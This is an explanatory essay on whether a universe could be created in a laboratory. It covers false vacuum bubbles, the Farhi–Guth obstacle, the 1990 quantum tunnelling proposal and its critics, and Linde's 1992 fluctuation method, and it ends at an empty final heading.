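# Creating a universe in the laboratory: Farhi, Guth and Linde on artificial inflation

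## Bubbles of false vacuum and the obstacle Farhi and Guth found in 1987

Theoretical physicists have asked whether someone with enough technology could create a universe in the laboratory by preparing a small patch of matter that would then grow, unaided, into a universe like ours. The question came out of inflationary cosmology, the theory that space expanded exponentially for a very short time in its first moments. Alan Guth, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the theory in 1980, and Andrei Linde, then a physicist in Moscow, was among those who fixed its early faults.

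The older big bang theory required the universe to start with an enormous amount of matter and energy. Guth's list in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* includes about 10^89 photons, as many electron-positron pairs, and 10^79 protons. The total mass one second after the start was 10^65 grams, some ten billion times the mass of the visible universe today, because expansion has since used up most of the energy. Inflation needs only one ingredient, roughly ten kilograms of false vacuum, so physicists asked whether someone could create a universe in a laboratory. The first firm answer, in 1987, was no, at least when quantum effects are ignored.

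### False vacuum and why it inflates

Fields fill all of space, and the energy of empty space depends on their values. Many particle theories contain a scalar field, which has a single number at each point. The field's energy is lowest in the true vacuum, but a graph of energy against field value also has a dip or a plateau at higher energy. A region where the field has a value in that dip or on that plateau is called a false vacuum. It may contain no particles, yet it has a huge energy density, and it lasts a long time because the field moves away from that value slowly.

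Guth uses a piston to show that false vacuum has negative pressure. He imagines a cylinder filled with false vacuum and surrounded by true vacuum, with a piston that is pulled out until the volume has grown by ΔV. A gas would thin out, but false vacuum keeps the same mass density ρ, because ρ depends only on the value of the field. The energy in the cylinder therefore rises by ρc²ΔV. Whoever pulled the piston must have supplied that energy by pulling against a suction. Since the pressure outside is zero, the pressure p inside must be negative. Setting the work, −pΔV, equal to the energy gained gives p = −ρc².

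In general relativity, both mass and pressure produce gravity. The rate at which gravity slows an expanding universe is proportional to ρ + 3p/c², which is −2ρ for false vacuum, so gravity pushes things apart. Distances inside the region grow as e^(Ht), where the expansion rate H is given by H² = 8πGρ/3. Because ρ stays constant, H does too, and the growth remains exponential until the false vacuum decays and its energy turns into hot particles. Energy is still conserved. The energy of a gravitational field is negative, and Guth (1996) explains in *A Universe in Your Backyard* that it becomes more negative at the same rate as the energy of matter increases.

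If the false vacuum expands faster than it decays, its total volume keeps increasing, and inflation ends in some places but never everywhere. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. The Planck scale is the energy, about 10^19 GeV, at which quantum effects of gravity become strong. One GeV, a billion electronvolts, is close to the energy in the mass of a proton.

### The recipe in numbers

The early papers use energies from grand unified theories, in which three of the four forces merge at roughly 10^14 to 10^16 GeV. Guth uses 10^14 GeV, which corresponds to a density of about 10^74 grams per cubic centimetre, some 10^60 times that of an atomic nucleus. The formula for H gives an expansion rate of about 7 × 10^33 per second at this density. Inflation has to stretch space by a factor of at least 10^25 to account for the universe we see, which takes about 10^-32 seconds at that rate.

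A patch must be larger than 1/H to keep inflating, or c/H in ordinary units, which here is about 4 × 10^-24 centimetres. A ball of false vacuum with that radius has a mass of (4π/3)ρ/H³. With the speed of light set to 1, substituting the formula for H reduces this to 1/(2GH), which comes to 27 kilograms.

Guth rounds to 10 kilograms, and all these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. His chapter gives the density as 10^75 in one place and 10^74 in another. It also gives the patch's diameter as 10^-24 centimetres, but a 1990 paper quoted in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) gives that number as the radius.

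The mass falls steeply as the energy scale of inflation rises. Aguirre and Johnson, in *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, put it near 10^28 grams, about the mass of the Earth, if inflation happens at 100 GeV, and at a hundredth of a gram if it happens at 10^17 GeV. Linde's 1992 proposal starts from even less. So the hard part is reaching the required density, which nobody knows how to do. Guth assumes that a civilisation in the distant future can do it, and asks what the laws of physics would then allow.

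### A bubble with a black hole on the outside

A ball of false vacuum in otherwise empty space presents a paradox. If the ball is larger than 1/H, it should inflate, but an outside observer would expect it to shrink, because the pressure is zero outside its surface and enormously negative inside. Steven Blau, Eduardo Guendelman and Guth resolved the paradox in *Dynamics of False Vacuum Bubbles* (1987) by solving the simplest case exactly.

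Blau, Guendelman and Guth divided spacetime into three parts. For a spherical region of false vacuum, the only solution to Einstein's equations is de Sitter space, which expands exponentially. For the spherical empty region around it, the only solution is the Schwarzschild geometry of a black hole with mass M. The third part is the wall between these regions, where the field passes from its false value to its true one. They treated the wall as a surface of zero thickness with a constant energy σ per unit area, which is called the thin-wall approximation.

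What remains is to join the pieces. Freivogel, Hubeny and colleagues (2005), in *Inflation in AdS/CFT*, give a general joining condition, which for empty surroundings becomes

√(ṙ² + 1 − H²r²) − √(ṙ² + 1 − 2GM/r) = 4πGσr

Here r is the wall's radius and ṙ is its rate of change, measured by a clock moving with the wall. Each square root measures how quickly spheres grow in the outward direction, one root just inside the wall and the other just outside it. The wall's energy accounts for the difference between the two roots. Either root can have a minus sign, which means the spheres shrink in the outward direction.

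Squaring away the roots and rescaling the variables leaves an equation that Aguirre and Johnson write as

(dz/dT)² = Q − V(z), with V(z) = −(z² + 2Y/z + 1/z⁴)

The equation for the bubble's motion has the same form as the equation for a particle moving along a line in a potential V. The position z stands for the bubble's radius and T for time. Y compares the energy of the false vacuum with the tension of the wall. The particle's energy, Q, is negative and rises towards zero as the bubble's mass increases. V has a single peak and falls without limit on both sides.

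A bubble below a certain critical mass cannot get over the hill. If it starts from zero size, it grows to a maximum and then collapses, a solution Guth calls bounded. On the other side of the hill is the bounce solution, in which a bubble contracts from infinite size, turns round and expands for ever. A bubble above the critical mass clears the hill and grows from zero size without stopping, which is the monotonic solution. For a light wall, the critical mass is the 1/(2GH) given in the recipe.

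A short calculation shows why. A bounded bubble is momentarily at rest at its largest size, so if its wall is light, nearly all its mass comes from the false vacuum and is about (4π/3)ρr³. The black-hole radius for that mass, 2GM, is H²r³. This is far less than r for a small ball and reaches r when r = 1/H. That is also the smallest radius at which the ball can inflate, so a ball large enough to inflate is also large enough to lie inside its own black hole.

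The minus sign resolves the paradox. With a light wall, the root for the outer side turns negative once the false vacuum inside has more mass than the whole object appears to have from a distance (negative gravitational energy makes up the difference). Someone moving outward from the wall then crosses smaller and smaller spheres before passing through a throat into the original space. The bubble is at the far end of a wormhole. The pressure still pushes the wall towards the false vacuum, as the outside observer expected, but at that end of the wormhole this makes the wall expand.

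Guth draws the monotonic case as four snapshots. The first shows flat space with a singular point in the middle. A small ball of false vacuum then replaces the point. The ball expands at the end of a neck by creating new space, while "the plane of the original space is unaffected". After about 10^-35 seconds, the neck pinches off and leaves a closed, isolated child universe. Only a black hole remains on our side, with the mass of a large dog and a radius far smaller than a proton's.

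So the expansion would not endanger the experimenter. McCabe points out in *How to create a universe* that the laboratory would be safe even without the black hole, because a bubble outside any black hole would have a lower pressure than its surroundings and could not push them aside. McCabe also corrects the picture of a severed neck. Spacetime as a whole stays connected, and only the slices that represent successive moments become disconnected, though signals still cannot cross from parent to child.

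In *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) tested a case without a thin wall. They placed a smooth spherical bump of a slowly changing field in a space that is flat far away, and solved Einstein's equations on a computer. Bumps with a radius below about 2.5/H collapsed into black holes. Larger ones inflated, and a narrow throat formed between the inflating centre and the flat space outside. This matches the 1987 result, with a somewhat higher threshold. But the bumps had to be expanding at the start. Brady and colleagues note that with a contracting start, inflation always fails unless some form of matter breaks the usual energy conditions.

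### Why the bubble needs a singularity

The problem with the monotonic solution is that it begins at a singularity, where spacetime ends and general relativity can no longer predict what happens. Guth and his MIT colleague Edward Farhi asked whether an experimenter could reach the solution's later stages without starting from a singularity. *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) addresses this question using a theorem about collapsing stars that Roger Penrose proved in 1965.

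If flashbulbs covering a sphere all go off together, one front of light runs outward and another runs inward. In ordinary space the outward front gains area and the inward front loses it. Inside a black hole both lose area, since everything there is falling in. In space that expands fast enough, as false vacuum does, both gain area, and physicists call the sphere antitrapped. According to Vachaspati and Trodden, in *Causality and Cosmic Inflation*, the area of the inward front in an inflating region changes at a rate proportional to H − 1/x, where x is the radius of the sphere. The H term comes from the expansion of space, and the 1/x term is the shrinkage any inward front would show. The inward front gains area when x is larger than 1/H, so every bubble big enough to inflate contains antitrapped spheres.

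The gravity of ordinary matter focuses light, so it can slow the spreading of a beam but never speed it up. The rate of spreading θ obeys dθ/dτ ≤ −θ²/2 along each ray, as long as no ray meets negative energy density, a requirement called the null energy condition. A light front that is spreading now was therefore spreading faster earlier. Its rate of spreading becomes infinite within a finite distance when traced back, so both fronts from an antitrapped sphere come to a focus in the past.

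Penrose's argument completes the proof. The region containing everything that could have influenced the sphere has an edge made of light rays. If each ray stops at a focus, the edge is a closed surface of finite size. Paths through time connect each point of the edge to one point of the space the laboratory began in, and together those points would have to cover all of that space. But the laboratory's space is infinite, and a finite closed surface cannot cover it. At least one light ray must therefore have a beginning, the initial singularity, which prevents it from reaching back as far as its focus.

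In *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008), Guendelman and Nobuyuki Sakai explain that a bubble large enough to become a universe must have started from a singularity, and that a bubble without one is too small to keep growing. Guth calls this initial singularity a white hole, which is the reverse of a black hole in that it throws matter out and lets nothing in. The big bang may have been a white hole, but there do not seem to be any today, and nobody knows how to make one. A natural bubble of false vacuum could avoid this problem because it could have existed since the big bang, a possibility that *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) mentions.

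### What the theorem assumes

In their proof, Farhi and Guth assumed that the bubble is spherically symmetric, that space becomes flat far from it (asymptotic flatness), and that matter obeys the null energy condition. Dropping any of these assumptions might offer a way around the obstacle.

The obstacle depends little on the assumption that the bubble's surroundings are flat. Space in a laboratory is already very nearly flat, and McCabe notes that the spheres causing the problem lie inside the bubble, so the air and equipment around it would change nothing. Vachaspati and Trodden found a matching result for a bubble in an expanding universe. An inflating patch there must start out larger than the 1/H of the universe around it, which today is billions of light years.

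The restriction to spheres is a real gap. For other shapes, Farhi and Guth could only state a condition that a bubble would have to meet to escape, and they did not know whether any bubble could meet it. Guth suspects that the gap reflects a limit of their mathematics and that no bubble can escape. The gap matters for real bubbles, which might not stay round, because Aguirre and Johnson found that ripples on many of these bubbles grow. Small dents would not be enough to allow an escape, though. On a sphere well beyond 1/H, both fronts gain area by a wide margin, so they would still gain area if the shape changed slightly. To escape, a bubble would have to be badly misshapen and stay that way while inflation acted to smooth it out.

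The theorem shows that a light ray has a beginning, which need not be a point of infinite density. Anthony Aguirre, in *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007), gives the example of de Sitter space, which has no singularity. Part of it still satisfies Penrose's conditions, but light rays begin in that part only because they enter it from the rest of the space.

Sakai and three colleagues used a related subtlety in 2006. In their calculation, which McCabe describes, the experimenter drops mass onto a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, until the monopole inflates. The resulting spacetime contains a singularity, but it lies in the experimenter's future, so the experimenter doesn't have to find one beforehand. The experimenter would still need a monopole, and nobody has found one yet.

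### Matter that breaks the energy condition

For a uniform fluid, the null energy condition requires that ρ + p not be negative, with the speed of light again set to 1. False vacuum has p = −ρ, so it just meets the condition, and the theorem applies despite the vacuum's repulsive gravity. The theorem would not apply to a fluid with p < −ρ.

Quantum fields can break the condition, as Farhi and Guth knew, but Guth was unsure whether a large enough region of such a state could exist. The physicist Aron Wall has since made that hope look fainter. *The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (2010) replaces the energy condition with a law of thermodynamics: the entropy of black holes together with that of everything outside them never decreases. The *Modave lectures on energy conditions in quantum field theory and semi-classical gravity* (2026) list child universes, and inflation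 restarted in flat surroundings, among the things this version restricts. They add that Raphael Bousso has recently closed a loophole in it that involved large quantum fluctuations. (Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven tried a different quantum route, tunnelling, in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*.)

In *Consistent NEC-violation* (2013), the Moscow physicist Valery Rubakov looked for a purely classical way around the obstacle using a new kind of matter, a family of hypothetical fields called Galileons. Their energy density ρ can begin near zero while their pressure p becomes strongly negative. The expansion rate H changes at a rate of −4πG(ρ + p), so it increases when ρ + p is negative. A region could then start in almost perfectly flat space, with no singularity in its past, and gradually reach rapid expansion. Cosmologists had already used this behaviour in a model of our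 own early universe called Genesis. Rubakov wanted Genesis to occur inside a large sphere, with ordinary vacuum outside.

The simplest models cannot do this. Genesis and the ordinary vacuum both have zero energy density at the start. In these models the energy density is a positive factor times a function Z, which depends on how fast the field is changing, so Z must be zero both at the centre of the sphere and far away. But Z must also rise all the way from one value to the other, because wherever it falls, the theory contains ghosts, disturbances with negative kinetic energy that make it unstable. If Z only rises, it cannot be zero at both ends. Rubakov showed that the same problem affects every theory with a single field, second-order equations and no built-in length scale, provided the field varies slowly through space.

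His remedy was a second field, which alters the properties of the first from place to place and so lets it evolve stably at every distance from the centre. The experimenter prepares a ball of the second field, light enough to be much larger than its black-hole radius, and arranges for the first field to run away sooner inside the ball than outside. H then rises inside the ball until 1/H falls to the ball's size. Antitrapped spheres then appear, and a neck forms soon afterwards.

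Rubakov's calculation covers only these opening stages, not the rest of Genesis, and he does not explain how anyone would make the ball and hold it still. His larger assumption is that the experimenter can choose which fields exist. He calls the model "rather contrived" and grants that the scenario may look completely unrealistic, though he does not think it hopeless. In his review of the following year, *The Null Energy Condition and its violation* (2014), he concedes that nobody has discovered a field of the kind he needs. He could imagine only indirect evidence, namely signs that our own universe once went through a Genesis phase or bounced back from an earlier contraction.

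## Farhi, Guth and Guven's 1990 route by quantum tunnelling

The 1987 theorem rests on classical equations, but quantum systems can do things that those equations forbid. An alpha particle in a uranium nucleus has too little energy to climb over the barrier that holds it in, yet it eventually escapes by quantum tunnelling. In 1990, Farhi, Guth and Guven asked whether a bubble of false vacuum could also tunnel, from a size that an experimenter could build to a size at which it would inflate.

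### The recipe

The experimenter makes a bubble below the critical mass, which is about 10 kilograms at 10^14 GeV, and sets it expanding at a moderate rate. Guth suggests making one either by cooling a hot region so that the field sticks at its false value or by squeezing a gas of particles that interact with the field. He and his colleagues did not work out either method in detail. The theorem permits such a bubble because it expands too slowly to need a singularity in its past. Aguirre and Johnson add that the wall must be outside the black-hole radius for the bubble's mass when the experiment begins.

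In classical physics, the bubble follows the bounded solution, expanding to a maximum radius and then collapsing. A bounce solution with the same mass exists on the other side of the potential hill. It describes a larger bubble that is momentarily at rest at its minimum radius. Farhi, Guth and Guven wanted to calculate the probability that the small bubble, when it stops expanding, tunnels to the large one instead of collapsing. The tunnelling requires no energy because both bubbles have the same mass. The large bubble then grows classically into a child universe.

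Tunnelling changes more than the bubble's radius, because the large bubble lies at the far end of a wormhole. In Aguirre and Johnson's description, someone outside would see the bubble expand, stop and vanish, leaving a black hole. Someone inside would see the wall recede and then disappear behind a horizon just as it was about to turn back.

### A geometry with negative volume

Quantum mechanics gives each outcome an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the probability. For a particle that meets a hill too high for it, the usual estimate of the amplitude is e^(−I), with Planck's constant set to 1. Here I is an action, a number that physicists calculate for a whole path from the energies along it. No ordinary path leads through the hill, so they calculate the action for a path in imaginary time. Making time imaginary reverses the sign of a squared speed, and the equation for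 the bubble's wall becomes

(dz/dT)² = V(z) − Q

This equation has solutions where V is greater than Q, which is the region under the barrier. The higher and wider the barrier, the larger the action and the smaller the tunnelling amplitude.

With gravity included, the path is a history of space itself. Imaginary time behaves like a fourth direction of space, so the history becomes a curved four-dimensional shape, called a Euclidean geometry. One end is the space containing the small bubble, and the other is the space containing the large one. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia had used such shapes in 1980 to calculate how fast a false vacuum decays. Farhi, Guth and Guven planned to take the same approach by finding the shape that solves Einstein's equations, calculating its action, and subtracting the action of a bubble that stays at its maximum radius for the same imaginary time.

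They found that no such shape exists. The path of the wall is well defined, but on a diagram of the Euclidean geometry it crosses both the initial and the final slice, which are supposed to be the edges. No ordinary geometry can fill the space between them, so they invented what they called a pseudomanifold. It resembles an ordinary curved space, except that the volume of a small piece can fall to zero and become negative, and some pieces then count negatively towards the action. *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* also describes a second method, which treats space as a quantum system changing in time. That method had flaws, which the three physicists blamed on how they had sliced spacetime into moments.

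Guth acknowledges that the missing geometry could mean that the approximation failed, that the thin wall makes no sense in imaginary time, or that the jump is impossible. He and his colleagues found the last explanation hard to believe. In quantum theory an amplitude is a sum over all histories that connect the start to the finish, including histories that break the classical equations. Ordinary geometries that break those equations do connect the small bubble to the large one. The jump would be impossible only if their contributions cancelled, as happens when a jump would violate a conservation law, and nobody could name a law that this jump would violate. Guth and his colleagues therefore conjectured that the jump is possible and that the pseudomanifold gives its probability.

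As expected, the magnitude of the action falls smoothly to zero as the bubble's mass approaches the critical mass, where the barrier disappears, and grows without limit as the strength of gravity G goes to zero, since there could be no wormhole without gravity. But by the standard conventions the action came out negative, which would make e^(−I) enormous. Farhi, Guth and Guven argued that the tunnelling must be exponentially unlikely whatever the sign.

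### A second derivation and the size of the probability

Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski, then at the University of Texas, reached the same answer in 1990 without using a pseudomanifold. They used a Hamiltonian method, which assigns a single wave function to the shape of space and the position of the wall. The wave function must satisfy the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, a gravitational counterpart of the Schrödinger equation. It rises or falls exponentially under the hill, and comparing its size on the two sides gives the probability of tunnelling. Guth reports that they encountered no inconsistencies.

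This is good evidence that the strange geometry came from the first method rather than the idea. It supports the number less strongly, because both calculations assume a thin wall, a perfect sphere, and gravity weak enough for a semiclassical approximation.

Guth puts the action at roughly 1/(GH²), which is the square of 1/H measured in Planck lengths of 1.6 × 10^-33 centimetres. At 10^14 GeV, 1/H is about 4 × 10^-24 centimetres, or 2.5 billion Planck lengths, and the square of that is 6 × 10^18. A more exact expression follows from formulas in de Alwis, Muia and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Transitions Between Minkowski and de Sitter Spacetimes*, who reworked the Hamiltonian calculation. If the wall is light and the exponent has the sign that makes tunnelling rare, the probability is about

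exp[ −(π/GH²)(1 − M²/M_c²) ]

where M is the bubble's mass and M_c the critical mass. For a bubble well below the critical mass, the exponent is about 2 × 10^19. Written out, the probability would be a decimal point followed by nearly 10^19 zeros. A heavier bubble helps less than one might hope: at 99 per cent of the critical mass the exponent is still about 4 × 10^17.

Guth treats such a probability as zero for a laboratory but not for the cosmos, because inflation might make a universe large enough for the tunnelling to happen somewhere in it.

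The chance of success rises very quickly with energy. H grows as the square of the energy scale, so the exponent falls as the fourth power of that scale. It is about 2 × 10^11 at 10^16 GeV and 2,000 at 10^18 GeV, and it drops below 1 near the Planck scale of 10^19 GeV, where an attempt to create a universe might well succeed. But the estimate is reliable only when the action is large. Near the Planck scale the action is small and quantum gravity is strong, and there is no accepted theory of quantum gravity.

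The sign of the exponent is still a problem. The Wheeler–DeWitt equation has both growing and shrinking solutions, and physicists need a further condition to choose between them. De Alwis and colleagues considered two such conditions for a jump from empty space. If the new universe must be expanding, the exponent is negative and the jump is rare, as in the 1990 result. If the wave function mixes expanding and contracting universes, as Stephen Hawking and James Hartle proposed for the origin of our universe, the exponent is positive and the "probability" is far greater than 1.

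De Alwis and colleagues can accept that because they calculate a relative probability, the weight of one state of the world divided by the weight of another. An inflating space has a vast number of possible states and empty space has only one, so a state picked at random is more likely to inflate. That reasoning may be sensible for comparing states, but it doesn't give the chance that an experiment succeeds. Their work supports the claim that the jump is possible much better than it supports the 1990 estimate of how often it happens.

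### Keeping the bubble alive and round

The alpha particle in a uranium nucleus strikes the barrier about 10^21 times a second for billions of years, so it has many chances to tunnel out. A small bubble of false vacuum has only one, because the potential has no dip in which it could rest. Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006), in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, say the bubble would collapse as soon as someone made it, with almost no time to tunnel. They credit the point to Eduardo Guendelman and Jacob Portnoy, who raised it in 1999 and proposed a field confined to the bubble's surface that would hold the bubble steady.

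The objection means that the experimenter has to build a new bubble for every attempt. It does not show that the 1990 calculation is wrong. De Alwis and colleagues read the result as the weight of tunnelling at maximum radius relative to the weight of falling back, which already applies to a single attempt.

Sakai and colleagues wanted a seed that lasts, so they chose the magnetic monopole. Its core is false vacuum, and its magnetic charge adds a dip to the potential, so the monopole can sit still or oscillate indefinitely. In their examples with the same charge and wall, the outcome depends on the mass. A monopole with GMH = 0.58 is stable, and one with 0.64 inflates. At 0.61 both kinds of solution exist, and an oscillating monopole may tunnel into an inflating one.

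The lighter monopole cannot tunnel. Its infinite exterior space would have to become a finite one with an exposed singularity, and the action for that change is infinite. The monopole at 0.61 already has a black-hole horizon, so nobody outside could see any tunnelling.

Waiting also gains very little unless the energy is extreme. The monopole's exponent again varies as 1/(GH²), and Sakai and colleagues expect tunnelling to be likely only near the Planck scale. With an exponent of 10^19, it hardly matters whether an attempt takes 10^-34 seconds or a billion years. The monopole solves the problem of the short-lived bubble and leaves the problem of the tiny probability where it was. (Linde raised two other objections to the 1990 calculation in his 1992 paper.)

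Aguirre and Johnson object that small ripples in the bubble's wall grow. A patch of wall that gets slightly ahead of its neighbours takes in more energy and moves further ahead. This matters little for an expanding bubble of true vacuum, because the bubble grows as fast as the ripples do. But a small bubble of false vacuum slows down and stops expanding, so the ripples become large relative to the bubble.

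They tested the most favourable case, a bubble that starts as a perfect sphere except for unavoidable quantum fluctuations. At inflation scales of 100 GeV and 10^14 GeV, these fluctuations alone destroyed the spherical shape if the bubble started at less than about a tenth of its maximum radius. Nobody knows how to calculate the tunnelling probability for such a distorted bubble. The distortions might also fill the interior with gravitational waves and other energy, preventing inflation even if tunnelling occurred.

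This is a serious difficulty for bubbles that arise by chance, which have no reason to start out large or round, but an experimenter has more control over both. At every energy Aguirre and Johnson examined, bubbles that started close enough to their maximum radius stayed nearly spherical. At 10^17 GeV the ripples grew only about tenfold and stayed small. The instability is therefore weakest at the high energies needed for tunnelling to have a realistic chance.

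### Pure states, mixed states and the boundary of a universe

The broadest objection applies however the bubble is made. It comes from AdS/CFT, a conjectured equivalence between a theory of gravity in anti-de Sitter space (AdS) and a quantum theory without gravity, called a conformal field theory (CFT), on the boundary of that space. Anti-de Sitter space is a universe with negative vacuum energy that acts like a box. Whatever happens inside the box corresponds to something on the boundary, where the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics apply.

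One of those rules is that an isolated system that starts in a pure state stays in one. A system is in a pure state when its quantum description is complete. It is in a mixed state when it is entangled with something the description leaves out, so the description gives only probabilities for various pure states.

Freivogel and colleagues applied the rule to the 1990 recipe. An experimenter can build the small bubble from ordinary ingredients, so it corresponds to a pure state on the boundary. They argued that a space with an inflating region behind a black hole corresponds to a mixed state. An isolated system can't go from a pure state to a mixed one, by tunnelling or otherwise, so the recipe must fail.

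The argument depends on the final state being mixed. Treating it as pure leads to a puzzle about entropy. The entropy of a horizon, which measures how many states it can hide, is its area divided by 4G. A black hole of mass M has entropy 4πGM², and an inflating space has entropy π/(GH²). Below the critical mass, the black hole has less entropy than the inflating space, so the boundary theory seems to have too few active states to describe the universe inside. For a light wall, this entropy shortfall equals the exponent in the tunnelling formula. Tom Banks and Leonard Susskind had already used entropy to argue against the recipe.

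If the boundary state is mixed, the puzzle is resolved, because the boundary theory no longer has to describe the inflating region, only a system entangled with it. Freivogel and colleagues' strongest argument for a mixed state comes from a special case in which the wall is balanced at rest far from the black hole's horizon. The space around that horizon looks like part of an eternal black hole, which has a second boundary on its far side, and physicists already knew that either boundary taken alone is in a mixed state.

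De Alwis and colleagues reply that the comparison with an eternal black hole fails here. An eternal black hole gives a mixed state because the description leaves out one of its two boundaries. A child universe has a closed-off region in place of the far side, so it has only one boundary and nothing is left out. On this view, the black hole's entropy counts only what an outside observer can access, and the interior may hold far more.

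They support this with a formula that Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi published in 2006, the year after Freivogel's paper. It equates the entropy of a boundary state with the area of a minimal surface in the interior, divided by 4G. For the whole boundary of a space with a child universe, the surface can slide through the wormhole and shrink to a point inside the inflating region. Its area is then zero, so the entropy is zero and the state is pure. De Alwis and colleagues thank Stephen Shenker, one of Freivogel's co-authors, for the argument.

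If the reply is right, the contradiction disappears, but that does not prove that the jump happens. Freivogel and colleagues had limited their conclusion to AdS, which is not the kind of space we live in, and admitted that they had not found the mistake in the 1990 calculation.

In 2025 physicists debated the broader question of whether a closed universe, one with no boundary, can have ordinary physics inside it in AdS/CFT. The puzzle was that some states of the boundary theory seemed to have two descriptions, one with a closed universe and one without. Netta Engelhardt and Elliott Gesteau argued against the closed universe in *Further Evidence Against a Semiclassical Baby Universe in AdS/CFT*, while Stefano Antonini and four colleagues defended it in *The Baby Universe is Fine and the CFT Knows It*. The dispute isn't specifically about the 1990 recipe, but its outcome could matter there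 because a child universe is closed once it has pinched off.

### Starting from flat space

The tunnelling route also conflicts with the standard theory of jumps between vacua. In formulas based on Coleman and De Luccia's work, the probability of a jump to a higher vacuum energy approaches zero as the energy of the starting vacuum does, which seems to rule out a jump from flat space.

De Alwis and colleagues trace the conflict to the denominator of their relative probability, which is the weight of the starting space. For a de Sitter space, the weight is e^(π/GH²). As H goes to zero, the space becomes flat, but the weight becomes infinite and the ratio vanishes. A black hole also becomes flat space as its mass goes to zero, but its weight tends to 1, so the ratio stays finite. They consider the black hole limit the right one for an experiment that starts from the state of lowest energy. This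 choice is reasonable, but the answer still depends on how one arrives at flat space.

Coudarchet, Freivogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time*, study tunnelling between two de Sitter spaces. They mention the creation of universes behind a black hole's horizon as a separate approach. In their Hamiltonian calculation, a bubble grows from zero radius inside a parent space that is already very large. Coleman and De Luccia's method gives the same rate, though it implies a very different history. This agreement is some encouragement for the Hamiltonian method that Fischler, Morgan and Polchinski used.

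It offers no easier method, however. When the new vacuum has the higher energy, the bubble can expand classically only after tunnelling to the parent universe's Hubble radius, 1/H, which is billions of light years in our universe.

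## Linde's 1992 paper and the idea that our universe was made

In October 1991 Andrei Linde, by then at Stanford, circulated a preprint called *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*. In it he uses a new method to estimate the chance of making a universe, and he ends by asking whether someone made ours. The science writer Zeeya Merali, in an essay republished by Big Think, reports that referees for *Nuclear Physics B* objected to that ending as a "dirty joke" that might offend religious readers. Linde changed the title and abstract but kept the passage, and the journal published the paper in 1992.

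### Two objections to the 1990 calculation

Linde called the 1990 papers on tunnelling very interesting, but doubted that anyone could make the bubble they describe. Farhi, Guth and Guven had assumed a bubble of false vacuum with a thin wall. Fields form thin walls in Guth's original version of inflation, but that version does not produce a universe like ours. In the standard versions that replaced it, the field slides slowly down a gentle slope, and Linde knew of no case where the thin-wall approximation would work.

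He also pointed out that nobody had shown how to make the first small bubble. The only method he knew was to heat a region until the field moved to its false value. In every realistic model, the thermal energy at that moment is far greater than the energy of the false vacuum. The bubble would be filled with hot particles and surrounded by more of them, so it would behave quite differently from an empty one. This is a serious problem for Guth's suggestion of cooling a hot region, but it applies less to his other suggestion, squeezing a gas of particles.

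### Waiting for the waves to pile up

Linde's method doesn't require a wall. It uses his own theory of chaotic inflation, in which inflation starts wherever a field φ has a large enough value over a large enough region. φ must be at least about the Planck mass, M_p, which is 10^19 GeV or roughly 10^-5 grams. The field must also be nearly uniform over a distance of about φ/√V, where V is its potential energy density, because otherwise the energy of its spatial variations prevents inflation.

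Even in empty space, quantum fields fluctuate in waves of every length, and once in a while many waves peak at the same place. Their sum follows a bell curve, so the chance of reaching a value φ is about

P ~ exp(−φ²/2⟨φ²⟩)

Here ⟨φ²⟩ is the average squared size of the fluctuations, counting only waves long enough to span the region. Long waves are weak, and Linde puts ⟨φ²⟩ at about V/(8π²φ²). For the potential V = λφ⁴/4, where the coupling λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself, φ cancels and leaves

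P ~ exp(−4π²/λ)

This is the chance of a fluctuation about 9/√λ standard deviations from the average. In the simplest chaotic model, λ must be about 10^-12, or inflation would leave the universe much lumpier than it is. The fluctuation is then nine million standard deviations from the average, and the probability is a decimal point followed by 17 trillion zeros. If λ is 1, the probability is about 7 × 10^-18.

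According to Linde, such an event does not violate energy conservation, because the space around the new region has negative energy and the total stays at zero. But a universe that forms in empty space has no momentum, so its formation has no definite location and nobody could arrange it in a laboratory.

Heating a region fixes the place and strengthens the long waves there. At temperature T the chance becomes about exp(−π²M_p/(T√λ)), which rises as the region gets hotter. But the energy of the hot particles grows as T⁴, and once it exceeds V the region cannot inflate. The problem Linde had found in the 1990 recipe therefore limits his own. The best temperature is about λ^(1/4)M_p, where

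P ~ exp(−π²/λ^(3/4))

For λ = 10^-12, the best temperature is about 10^16 GeV and the exponent is about 10^10, so the probability still has more than four billion zeros after the decimal point. For λ = 1, the experimenter must reach the Planck temperature, and the chance is about one in 20,000.

The figure of one in 20,000 is very uncertain because each exponent includes an unknown factor of order one. Doubling the exponent would change the figure to one in 400 million. Linde tested the method on tunnelling problems with known answers and found that it gave the right formula up to such factors. In the thin-wall formula from the previous section, the exponent is about 1.5/λ at the energy density Linde's field has when φ = M_p. By either method, then, the probability is negligible if the coupling is weak but might not be if it is strong.

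Observations do not rule out a strong coupling. Linde notes that in a theory with several fields, the smallest coupling determines how lumpy universes become, while the largest determines how easily they form. An experimenter would therefore want the most strongly coupled field in nature, if a suitable one exists. A field whose particles have a mass near M_p would also work.

Linde gives the starting mass as about a hundred kilograms for inflation at grand unified energies. For chaotic inflation that starts near the Planck density, he gives a few Planck masses (about 10^-5 grams each). With λ = 10^-12 and φ = M_p, his formula M_p³/√V gives about 20 grams. Lower energies make the task harder because 1/H is longer, so the waves must fill a larger region.

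Linde admits that a region with a large, uniform field might be contracting when it forms, and could collapse before it inflates. He expects the repulsive gravity of a region much larger than 1/H to turn the contraction round in time. Contracting starts failed in simulations by Brady and colleagues, which gives some reason for doubt, though the simulations did not include the quantum effects Linde relies on.

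The other weakness is that the waves may take much longer than 1/H to come together. If the region starts to inflate early, its expansion may push away the waves still arriving. The method would then give only the probability of making a small bubble, which would still have to tunnel to a larger size, and Linde's figures would be upper limits. He thinks the problem is mild when φ is close to M_p, because the waves then need only a few times 1/H, and inflation stretches short waves into long ones that replace those it pushes away.

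### What the makers could choose

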